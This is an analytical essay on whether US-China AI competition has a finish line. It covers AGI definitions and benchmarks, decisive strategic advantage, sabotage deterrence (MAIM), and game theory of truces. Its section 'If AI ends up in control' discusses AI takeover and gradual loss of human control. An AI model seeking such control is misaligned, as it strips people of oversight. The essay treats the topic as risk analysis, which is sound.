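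Other sceptics have different requirements. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet. Ben Goertzel, another pioneer, has used Astra and finds it works faster than he does but lacks a creative spark. The AI critic Gary Marcus answered Huang by pointing to ten very different tasks that he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who was more optimistic about AI progress. They had proposed that completing at least eight would be strong evidence of generality.

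AGI Society found no generally accepted test for AGI, and Astra's results did not settle whether it was AGI. OpenAI reported that Astra solved 97.6% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, but scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench. On ARC-AGI-3, in which a system has to work out the rules of unfamiliar environments, Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. The organisers had already warned that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

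China's government has not accepted AGI as the goal of a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the country's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. In the latest Five-Year Plan, the government promises only to “explore development paths” for general AI. The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI have said they want to build AGI. But several prominent Chinese scientists, including Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, think AGI needs a body that can act in the physical world. An American system without a body could therefore score 100% on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale and not meet Zhu's definition.

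### What would happen after AGI

OpenAI's charter includes something close to a rule for leaving the race. OpenAI promises to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start helping it if that project comes close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project will succeed within two years. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, and it would have to judge for itself whether a rival was close enough and careful enough. The promise no longer applies if Brockman is right that OpenAI has already reached AGI.

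Kapoor and Narayanan think a declaration of AGI would change little even if everyone accepted it. By calling AGI "not a milestone", they mean that no threshold of capability will have sudden consequences, a broader claim than saying competition would continue. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which had undeniably exploded and affected the war almost immediately. They expect AGI's arrival to be neither as clear nor as immediate in its effects.

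They argue that a technology has its economic effect only after companies design products around it, train workers and reorganise, which took decades with electricity and computers. Like Arbel and Tokson, they expect knowledge to leak too fast for one country to gain lasting dominance, since hundreds of thousands of specialists work on AI, mostly in private companies. Froman, who heads the Council on Foreign Relations, similarly asks in *China, the United States, and the AI Race* what the winning country could do with a lead of perhaps six months to change its position.

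On catastrophic risks, Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish a system's capability from its power to act in the world. They argue that no level of capability makes losing control inevitable, because people decide how much power to give a system. They also warn that AI companies have enormous incentives to announce AGI, whether or not the announcement means anything.

Narayanan has described a fairly near future in which chief executives could leave most of their big decisions to AI. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that such systems would be AGI or something very close to it. This suggests that AGI would be important, but it doesn't answer the point about suddenness.

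A better reply is that slow adoption holds AI companies back less than anyone else, because they can use a new model in their own research as soon as they have trained it. If AI did most of that research, AI's abilities might jump before the rest of the economy had adjusted to the previous generation of models. Kapoor and Narayanan expect bottlenecks in computing power, data and ideas, but concede that they could be wrong, in which case the effects might be abrupt. They add that definitions of AGI would not help detect this change, since AI might automate research before it counted as AGI, or long afterwards.

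There may be a threshold that matters, but it is probably not the one companies have been announcing. Competitors would also have a reason to continue after reaching the threshold that matters, because each improvement would help produce the next. Goertzel and the other researchers who popularised the term AGI always expected machines to pass the human level, which Goertzel calls “an arbitrary point”.

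AI companies could still, in principle, agree on a finish line, such as a score of 95%, as the genome rivals did. But Celera had another business to turn to, whereas an AI company that stopped improving its models would soon lose customers to one that didn't.

### Tests passed without a stop

Humanity's Last Exam is a test of reasoning across many academic fields. Phan and colleagues introduced it in early 2025 in a paper of the same name, which reported a best score of 8% on the full set of questions. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2% with tools in September 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 74.2%, also with tools. Nobody had set a passing mark, so no company could have finished the exam, and its makers have since issued a refined version.

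Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, lists six models that set a new record on it between November 2025 and June 2026. One came from Google, four from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. None of the first five held the record for more than eight weeks. The gaps between records were also small. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 in April and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June. Epoch's error ranges are about 159 to 165 for the first and 159 to 166 for the second, so it isn't certain that the lead changed hands.

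Famous unsolved problems in mathematics make much better finish lines. Mathematicians state them precisely in advance, a computer can often check the answer, and a theorem can be proved for the first time only once. AI has crossed several of these lines. In November 2026 it helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. Two months earlier, as AGI Society reports, OpenAI had disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. An unreleased model produced the proposed proof, and OpenAI then used GPT-6 Astra to formalize and verify it.

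The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November. The conjecture, about which algebraic calculations are unavoidably long, had been open since the late 1970s. The proofs ended the contest to prove it first, much as Amundsen's arrival ended the race to the South Pole. But the companies were competing to build the systems that found the proofs, and that competition continued.

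According to Musser, when programs beat people at chess and Go, researchers redefined what separated humans from machines. AI companies now have the opposite incentive and try to erase the distinction. Either way, when a model passes a test, people argue about what the test measured while the next model is already in training.

### Dominance, market share and adoption

The American government has declared goals other than AGI. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 begins by placing the United States in a race for "global dominance" in AI. Some officials do not believe in AGI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea that AGI was imminent a distraction that events had effectively proved wrong, according to Transformer.

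Dominance is a relative goal, like the superiority that rivals seek in Huntington's account of arms races. The leader keeps it only by staying ahead, and the other side has a strong incentive to overtake it. Dominance could end the competition only if the lead were too large for anyone to overcome, which strategists call a decisive strategic advantage. In a Foreign Affairs essay, former Pentagon official Colin Kahl rejects the idea of a single finish line and argues that neither the United States nor China can achieve true dominance in technology.

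According to Kahl and Mitre, David Sacks, then the White House's senior adviser on AI, would call it winning if 80% of the world used the American "tech stack" and losing if 80% used China's. The stack is the chips, data centres, models and standards on which AI runs. Each country's share can be hard to measure because a customer can combine parts of both stacks. If a Brazilian company runs a Chinese model on Nvidia processors, both the United States and China can count it as a customer. Sacks himself argued that it was better to have Chinese AI systems running on American chips than to push China into making its own. His definition also doesn't cover shares between 20% and 80%, and a country that reached 80% one year could fall below it the next.

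China's goals look more like Kennedy's because they have dates. Froman cites targets of having AI in 70% of key sectors by 2027, 90% by 2030 and all of them by 2035. An auditor could at least try to check these. But they are targets for a national programme that no one else is racing towards, and China can meet them whatever the United States does. AI will also keep changing, so a factory that adopts it in 2027 will need something better by 2035.

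Kapoor and Narayanan favour competing over adoption. They rely on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that using a general-purpose technology productively matters far more to a country's economy than inventing it. In 2025 they judged that the United States was well ahead in the conditions for adoption, such as cloud computing and workforce training. Froman looked at factories instead and found that China installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, compared with about 34,000 in the United States. Both comparisons are reasonable, but they put different countries ahead. Competition over adoption can therefore be important, perhaps more important than the race for AGI, even if no one can say who has won.

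Kahl and Mitre, who divide the competition into five races, reach a similar view. They give the United States a narrow lead in the race to innovate, which they identify with AGI, but a much weaker position in the other four. In the military race, for example, they think slow procurement keeps American agencies from getting the latest models early, while China can move commercial technology into its armed forces more quickly. The United States could therefore reach AGI first and still lose the wider contest. The only sensible aim in the race to the bottom on safety is to stay out of it, and Kahl and Mitre suggest that the two governments start by sharing information about AI accidents.

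### The case for calling it a race

When the Action Plan came out, President Donald Trump declared that America had started the AI race and was going to win it. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* summarizes the arguments of policy experts and executives who describe AI development as a race. They think the United States and China are competing head to head for research breakthroughs and control of technical standards. They also expect the world to end up relying either on American AI built on democratic values or on AI controlled by the Chinese Communist Party. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said the “real threat to AI safety” would be any country other than the United States setting the global standard.

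This case rests on the prize gap and does not depend on AGI or any other finish line. If other countries build their hospitals, armies and schools around whichever system reaches them first, and find it expensive to switch, then hurrying makes sense even though the competition never ends. Just Security's *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025) accepts the need for urgency but recommends preparing for a marathon.

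The word also helps raise money and pass laws, as it did for Apollo. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that people in Washington can get anything done by attaching the word "China" to it. She was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan appeared, and a Chinese participant there said its opening line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety measures.

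## Whether a decisive advantage could end the competition

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other strengths that are enough for an actor “to achieve complete world domination”. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that anything else could be the end point of an AI race. They note that countries compete to be rich, but there is no GDP race. They add that losing would be much less frightening without a decisive advantage at stake, because the losers might catch up.

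The argument that a decisive advantage would be a real finish line has four premises: a lead in AI becomes military and economic power, the lead lasts long enough for its holder to use that power, the holder uses it to stop everyone else from building comparable AI, and the others cannot prevent this. The argument needs all four, so someone can be moderately confident in each premise and still doubt the argument as a whole. For example, if the first premise has a 70% chance of being true, and each of the others has a 70% chance given the earlier ones, the chance that all four are true is about 24%.

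### From better AI to military power

People who expect a decisive advantage argue that AGI could do most or all work and that large groups of AI systems could speed up research. They think this would make a country much richer and more inventive, and that it would soon have much better weapons as a result.

Economic growth alone would take a while to matter. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern Branwen imagines a winner whose economy grows by 10% or more in the year before its rival catches up. If the rival grew by 4% in the same year, a winner growing by 10% would gain only about 6% on it.

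Military dominance also requires building weapons. In 2023 Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe argued from the history of earlier general-purpose technologies that advances in AI would probably not turn quickly into military dominance. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones, and robotics has progressed too slowly for AI to mass-produce them soon. Arbel and Tokson expect the final bottlenecks to be hardware, industrial capacity and electricity, where China may have the advantage. China's electricity boom could help it narrow the gap in AI itself, according to Yew and Wen's *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (2026).

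The United States could therefore have better designs but still have to wait for the kinds of factories and power stations that China already had. This limit would weaken with time, since AI that was good at robotics could help build the factories. The limit matters most if the lead lasts only months.

Nuclear weapons are a harder obstacle, because a leader could not safely dictate terms to a nuclear power unless it could disable almost the whole arsenal. If the rival has 100 missiles and each has an independent 1% chance of surviving an attack, the chance that at least one survives is 63%. Arbel and Tokson point out that many Chinese nuclear systems, like American and Russian ones, are not on networks that a cyberattack could easily reach.

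Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe other ways AI could threaten a nuclear arsenal, such as locating missiles and submarines or controlling fast autonomous weapons that knock out command centres. They worry that a country would put its own forces on higher alert if it merely suspected its rival of having such abilities. The country leading in AI could therefore make nuclear deterrence less stable long before it could safely ignore its rival's nuclear weapons.

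Even far stronger powers have often failed to make weaker peoples obey them. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, points to the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and to the more extreme case of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal. Its few inhabitants have Stone Age technology and have violently driven off people who tried to make contact. The island is weak evidence, as Mateusz partly concedes, because no industrial country has much to gain there. The wars are better evidence, but they mostly show how hard it is to govern a hostile country. To end the competition, a leader in AI would only have to stop its rivals' AI projects, which might take less power than Bostrom's definition requires.

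### How long a lead lasts

Estimates of the American lead over China changed considerably during the autumn of 2026. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that China was closing the gap in September. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap at about 3%, the lowest on record. Mozilla estimated that Chinese open-weight models were four months behind the best American ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. But by late November, Ahmed (2026) was reporting in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could grow to nine months.

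These figures conflict less than they seem to, because a small difference in test scores can still take months to close, and the last estimate allows for new restrictions. Chinese developers had relied on smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented in data centres outside China, and the outputs of American models. In November the US government and the American laboratories moved to block all three at once, according to *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026), which puts the lead before then at three to six months.

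The size of the lead depends partly on what the leader does. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates the abilities that Chinese developers produce with their own chips, staff and data from those they derive from the United States. The aim is to learn how the gap would change if American companies slowed down, which matters for current proposals to pace development. If much of China's ability is derived, American companies could also lengthen their lead by guarding their models better, without progressing any faster.

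They haven't found this easy so far. Arbel and Tokson argue that knowledge leaks, and the four months between OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 are only part of their evidence. Google developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and published it in 2017. OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. Anthropic has documented distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Their campaigns involved more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

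Spies could take a more direct route by stealing a model's trained parameters. A country that did this would not stay far behind, provided it had the chips and engineers to use them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a scale of five security levels, of which only the highest would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Experts generally place AI companies at the second or third level, and the companies are unlikely to reach the fourth or fifth within a few months.

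Recursive self-improvement could keep the leader ahead despite these leaks. If AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, the leader may have a far better model by the time a rival has copied the old one. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. METR's staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

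METR estimated that Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as measured on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

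However, a decisive advantage depends on the gap between competitors, and METR measured one company's speed. When it included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4 times the old rate. METR thinks Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other developers tune their models more closely to the tests. We can't tell from either explanation whether Anthropic is pulling away from its rivals.

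METR also had to leave most of its most informative evidence out of the public version because Anthropic thought that evidence could speed up other developers. Anthropic evidently expects that competitors would benefit from learning its methods, and that it can keep at least some of those methods secret.

Acceleration can make a lead more valuable without making it last longer. Suppose a follower reaches every level of capability nine months after the leader. If the leader's pace doubles once, the gap grows from nine months of progress at the old pace to 18 and then stays there. If the pace instead rises smoothly, doubling every year, the gap equals 14 months of progress at the old pace after one year, 28 after two and 56 after three, even though the follower is still nine months behind by the calendar.

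Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a numbered scale of AI capability and doubt that a one-level lead at any point on it would let a developer dominate its rival. A decisive advantage might require reaching level 30 while the rival is at level 15. If the rival is only a short time behind, the leader could open a gap that wide only if its progress kept accelerating. Arbel and Tokson doubt that it would, because returns to technological effort usually diminish, and they expect competitors to catch up once their own systems start to improve themselves.

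China may not have enough chips to follow closely. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate that Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has capacity equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much, and Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei's total output of computing power is about a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's and think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030.

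If progress depends mostly on computing power, a gap like this could become a long lead. Even a stolen model is less useful to a country that can run fewer copies of it. But the relative importance of chips and ideas can change. Arbel and Tokson argue that much of the American lead before o1 came from chips, data and money, and that o1's new method shifted the competition to algorithms, where Chinese laboratories could innovate.

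China could therefore lag by several years, but probably only if the restrictions hold and AI research keeps accelerating. A single American company would have a much shorter lead, because domestic competitors have usually overtaken the record holder within weeks.

### What the winner would do next

Branwen asks what a country would do if it reached AGI a year before its rivals. It could hack Chinese AI programmes, or lobby the United Nations to ban rival AGIs and approve air strikes on the Chinese mainland. It could share or license the technology to buy China off. Or it could enjoy the economic growth until the Chinese systems arrived. Branwen complains that people who favour racing rarely say which of these they would choose, or why a government would go through with it. Asking the AGI for a plan does not help if the government would refuse to carry out any plan that would work.

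Arbel and Tokson think a lasting military victory would require the winner to permanently disable its competitor. The winner could conquer the other country, destroy its ability to do AI research and then monitor it continually, or threaten it with annihilation. They regard such an unprovoked attack as a moral and geopolitical catastrophe, and argue that politicians who talk about winning should say openly if this is what they mean.

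The United States once had a monopoly on nuclear weapons, which it could have used to end its competition with the Soviet Union. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. Branwen thinks this plan could have preserved American nuclear supremacy, but that no government was ever going to carry it out. Mateusz adds that the United States did not strike Pyongyang in the early 2000s either.

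These cases are good evidence that American governments hesitate to use terrible means to keep a lead. They are weaker evidence about what a government would do if it could stop a rival's AI programme easily and without killing anyone. Much of the disagreement is about whether such means would exist. If a leader's AI could quietly and repeatedly disable foreign data centres, the historical comparison would be much weaker.

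Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave one of the more specific answers in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Under his plan, a coalition of democracies would restrict its adversaries' access to chips and build military superiority, while offering the benefits of AI to countries that supported it. The adversaries would eventually prefer accepting the offer to competing. Mateusz objects that the plan relies on China being unable to catch up without foreign chips, and thinks the coalition would have only a short time to secure its position.

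Steven Adler, who worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, argues that a good outcome for the United States might require containing China, which means keeping it from ever reaching certain capabilities. If a Chinese system could disrupt American nuclear command even a small percentage of the time, an American system that could do the same to China more reliably would not remove that danger. The United States would also have to verify that China had stopped trying. Adler thinks this might take a dominant lead, and that researchers have badly neglected ways to confirm that a country is not building AGI.

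The United States and China each have an interest in containing the other's AI. The methods that would verify that a defeated rival had stopped developing AI could also verify a negotiated halt, so a country that could enforce its victory might not have needed to race.

Enforcement would also never end. As algorithms improve and chips get cheaper, more countries and eventually smaller groups could build what only the leader can build now. The winner would have to keep watching all of them. A decisive advantage could end the competition between states in this way, but the winner couldn't cut its spending the way the United States did after the Moon landing.

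### Sabotage by countries that are behind

A country that expected a rival to gain permanent control would have a reason to attack before that happened. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, proposes using this danger as a source of stability. Its proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is named after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which any attacker can expect to be destroyed in return.

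Under MAIM, rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI. They could damage the project covertly, attack it openly over computer networks or, as a last resort, strike its data centres with missiles. Every government would expect this, so none would try to build superintelligence alone. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that such threats cost less and are less likely to fail than an all-out race. A threat to ruin a training run is also easier to believe than a threat to destroy cities, because carrying it out need not kill anyone.

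The threat of attacking data centres may not work for long. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that progress also comes from better algorithms and chips, which an attack on a single data centre cannot remove. Developers may eventually be able to train advanced systems without huge data centres. Deterrence could then delay progress, perhaps usefully, but not stop it.

Cyberattacks could also become harder just when states needed them most. A well-funded project could use many AI systems to find and fix weaknesses in its software. Mateusz cites Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium enrichment equipment. Its designers needed several years of preparation and extensive intelligence about the target. China has more and better-trained technical staff than Iran, and strong reasons to protect an AI project. If sabotage and hacking stopped working, states could attack such a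 project only with missiles.

Deterrence also requires governments to agree roughly on what would provoke an attack. They can recognize a nuclear launch or test, but AI capability keeps changing. A government might bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training a dangerous system there. Another might not take superintelligence seriously and carry on without realizing it was close to provoking an attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that the main governments must already believe in MAIM for it to work.

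They also consider whether a long standoff would produce more dangerous AI, since each side would want systems that could outwit and resist the other. But a standoff would also give researchers more time to learn how to control such systems. They cannot say whether deterrence or a race carries the greater risk of nuclear escalation. They conclude that deterrence deserves more study, but do not recommend it in most circumstances.

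MAIM could prevent a decisive advantage even if it were not stable. If trailing countries can keep delaying the leader or stealing its models, its lead may never become large enough to be decisive. But a leader that expected these attempts to fail might go ahead anyway, and both sides would learn whether it was right only after an attack.

### If AI ends up in control

A state or company has a decisive advantage only if it controls its AI. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) predicts that if the race continues much longer, AI itself will inevitably win. He argues that AGI will absorb power rather than grant it to its builders, because people cannot control a system they can neither understand nor predict. Mateusz quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, who calls the contest a suicide race because both sides lose massively if either crosses the finish line.

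"Inevitable" is too strong unless controlling such systems is impossible, which nobody has established. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum need only the weaker claim that control becomes harder when AI improves very quickly. Even that claim weakens the case for a decisive advantage, because rapid self-improvement is both the most plausible way to get far ahead of a rival that copies quickly and the situation in which the leader is most likely to lose control.

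People could also lose control gradually, without any AI system rebelling. Companies and governments might hand over one decision after another to AI systems because their competitors were doing the same, until people had little influence over the result.

An AI's owner could do terrible damage even if the AI were not powerful enough to conquer the world. Mateusz argues that a system might be able to destabilize civilization without being able to reliably shift the balance of power towards one country. Someone who doubts that AI could give a country a decisive advantage can therefore still take catastrophic risk seriously. If AI itself took control, the contest between the United States and China might end with neither having won.

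### The case for racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the case for racing before they argue against it. That case assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that sole control of it would bring a decisive advantage, that a country's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that some other country is racing or soon will be. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made this case in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. In the same year, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to set up a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

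People who favour racing argue that slower progress in AI would also slow progress in safety, because safety researchers need advanced systems to study and may need their help with the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if racing doubles the pace, each generation of AI is available for only half as long before another replaces it, so researchers get less done with each one. Tests for dangerous abilities also lose most of their value if competition keeps a developer from stopping when a system fails one.

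Technical safety would not be enough anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five dangers: takeover by AI with the wrong goals, misuse of AI that obeys its owner, preventive war, a cascade of smaller disruptions, and the gradual transfer of power to AI. If each had an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 23%. Making AI reliably follow its designers' intentions would remove only the first danger, lowering the total to about 19%. Reducing the other four would require laws, treaties and institutions, which take time to build.

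Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum score each outcome to show how their objections change the choice. Higher scores are better, and only their order matters.

| Outcome | The case for racing | After counting the added risks | After doubting a decisive advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side races | 3 each | 3 each | 3 each |
| One side races alone | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other |
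| Both race | 2 each | 1 each | 1 each |

In the case for racing, the competition is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a race. With all the objections included, racing while the other side holds back is worth no more than mutual restraint, so racing is no longer always the better choice.

Racing is never the worse choice. If the rival holds back, a country scores 3 whether it races or holds back. If the rival races, the country scores 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. On these scores, a government with any doubt that its rival will hold back should race.

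Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore rely on how one side's choice affects the other's. If we treat the scores as exact amounts and suppose that racing makes the rival certain to race too, a racer always gets 1. A country that holds back gets 3 if its rival does the same and 0 if its rival races, so holding back is better on average as long as the chance that the rival races anyway is below two thirds. They also expect cooperation to bring benefits of its own, and note that a catastrophe could be worse than a rival's victory. Tan, who models states that deploy AGI at an expected loss, assumes instead that the rival will go ahead regardless.

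In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum believed that no race to AGI was under way. Governments had invested little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were open-weight. The American restrictions of November 2026 make that description less accurate, since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would expect a country in a race to obstruct its competitors.

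### Recognizing a decisive lead

A decisive strategic advantage would end the competition, because its holder could prevent anyone else from competing. But it would make a poor finish line. No government would accept its own subjection as the agreed result of a fair contest, and no outsider could check in advance whether a rival was about to win. That would depend on how far ahead the leader was, how many nuclear missiles would survive an attack, and what the leader was willing to do. Some of this would become clear only when the leader tried to use its advantage.

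Even the parts that outsiders can measure are uncertain. Cottier and Bye's 90% confidence interval for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, a fourfold range, even though the buildings are visible in satellite images. Capability is harder to judge. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive private data, more than a foreign government would have, but could establish only that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

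Governments will therefore have to act on guesses. Mateusz considers what would happen if the United States raced for a decisive advantage that nobody could reach. The United States might gain nothing over China, and the two could end up in a standoff like the Cold War, but with more powerful weapons and with proxy wars that might grow into a direct war. Or the United States might gain enough power to bargain harder, or even to win a war with heavy losses, but not enough to impose its will. It would then have to decide whether to use that power before China caught up.

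Arbel and Tokson argue that treating AI as a race can set off a security dilemma, which then makes the race look real. A government that could otherwise tolerate a nine-month lag might cut its own safety work, or attack, if it believed those months would give its rival permanent control.

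## Why agreements to stop are both easier and harder without a finish line

Two rivals in a prisoner's dilemma, like the one in the case for racing, can both prefer a truce and still fail to keep one. If they face the same choice repeatedly, they can punish each other for breaking a truce. Whether the threat of punishment preserves the truce depends partly on whether they expect the contest to end.

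### When there is always another round

In *Discounted Repeated Games*, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham use a version with simple numbers. If both sides hold back, each gets 3 (the reward, R). If both push ahead, each gets 1 (the punishment, P). If only one pushes ahead, it gets 5 (the temptation, T) and the other gets 0. In a single round, each side does better by pushing ahead, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1.

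Suppose both competitors know that they will play exactly ten rounds. In the tenth round, neither has a future to protect, so both push ahead. In the ninth, they know what will happen in the tenth, so holding back would gain them nothing, and they push ahead then too. The same reasoning applies to the eighth round and every earlier one, so cooperation never starts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the argument also works if the players don't know the exact length of the game but all know the maximum number of rounds.

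The argument has nowhere to start if another round is always possible. Each side can then threaten permanent retaliation, which means holding back until the rival pushes ahead once and pushing ahead forever afterwards. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a side gives to the next round compared with the present one. It is low if the side is impatient or thinks the contest may soon be over. A side that keeps the agreement gets R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A side that cheats gets T once and P from then on. Keeping the agreement is at least as good when

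R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With the payoffs above, δ must be at least 2/4, or 0.5. If cheating yields 20 instead of 5, δ must be at least 17/19, or about 0.89. Cheating is also more tempting if the rival is slow to notice. If the rival takes n rounds to notice, the cheater collects T in each of them, and δⁿ must reach the same threshold.

| Cheating pays | Rival notices after 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 5 rounds |
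|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Sufficiently patient rivals could keep the agreement in all of these cases, but not if one of them could win for good by cheating. Suppose the cheater gains a decisive advantage, so that its victim can no longer retaliate and it collects 5 in every later round. Getting 5 forever is better than getting 3 forever at any value of δ. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, describes the same difficulty in settling civil wars, where a faction that takes over the state may be able to cripple the other permanently. Two governments might therefore keep a truce if both think a lost lead can be recovered, but not if either thinks it can win for good by cheating.

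In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó tested the basic theory with volunteers who played for money. They cooperated 9% of the time in one-round games and 38% when each round had a three-in-four chance of leading to another. Players also cooperated more from the start in games with no known end than in fixed-length games that lasted as long on average. In the final round of the fixed-length games, they cooperated about as rarely as in one-round games.

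Dal Bó also compared two sets of payoffs when the chance of another round was one half. Under the formula, cooperation required a δ of 0.45 with the first set and 0.54 with the second, so the theory allowed it only with the first. Both players cooperated in almost 19% of outcomes with the first set and less than 3% with the second. The difference fits the theory well, but 19% is still low. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, likewise found across many experiments that cooperation was more likely where the theory allowed it.

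The theory predicts too little cooperation in games with a known end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people in long games of fixed length behave much like people in games of unknown length until the last few rounds. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, found that the details of the game strongly affect how much players cooperate at first, although the backward argument implies they should never cooperate. Fearon adds that the argument can fail if players are unsure when the last round will come.

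The sides in a technological race usually don't know when it will end. The Moon race had a definite goal but no set final day, and nobody can say when AGI would arrive. The approaching end is therefore probably a smaller threat to an agreement than the prize, since a side might win the race by breaking the agreement.

### Bargaining over terms that will last

Rivals have to choose an agreement before they can keep one, and they usually disagree about which to choose. Fearon models this as a contest of patience. Two states can choose between two deals, both better than no deal, but each prefers a different one. Each waits for the other to give way and meanwhile goes without the benefits of an agreement. Once they settle on a deal, they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma to enforce it.

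States that care more about the future find a deal easier to enforce. But they also bargain harder, because better terms will benefit them for many years and they lose relatively little from a short delay. Suppose a state gains a fifth more from its preferred deal than from the other deal, compared with having no deal. In the slowest equilibrium of Fearon's model, the average delay is then one year if both states discount the future by 10% a year, and five years if they discount it by 2%.

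Parties have less reason to hold out for better terms when an agreement will matter only briefly. Central banks steadying a currency argue about who should pay, but they do not hold out for years over terms that will soon be irrelevant. Russia and Japan, by contrast, have disputed the Kuril Islands since the Second World War. Rivals close to a finish line might therefore agree on terms quickly but be unable to trust each other to keep them. In an open-ended contest, they might be able to enforce any of several agreements but never settle on one.

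Deadlines can also end a standoff. In the trade talks that concluded in 1967, governments made the key concessions only when the American negotiators' authority from Congress was about to run out.

Fearon thinks his model explains much of the early nuclear arms race. In June 1955 John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. Dulles considered the arms race costly but expected the United States to get better terms later.

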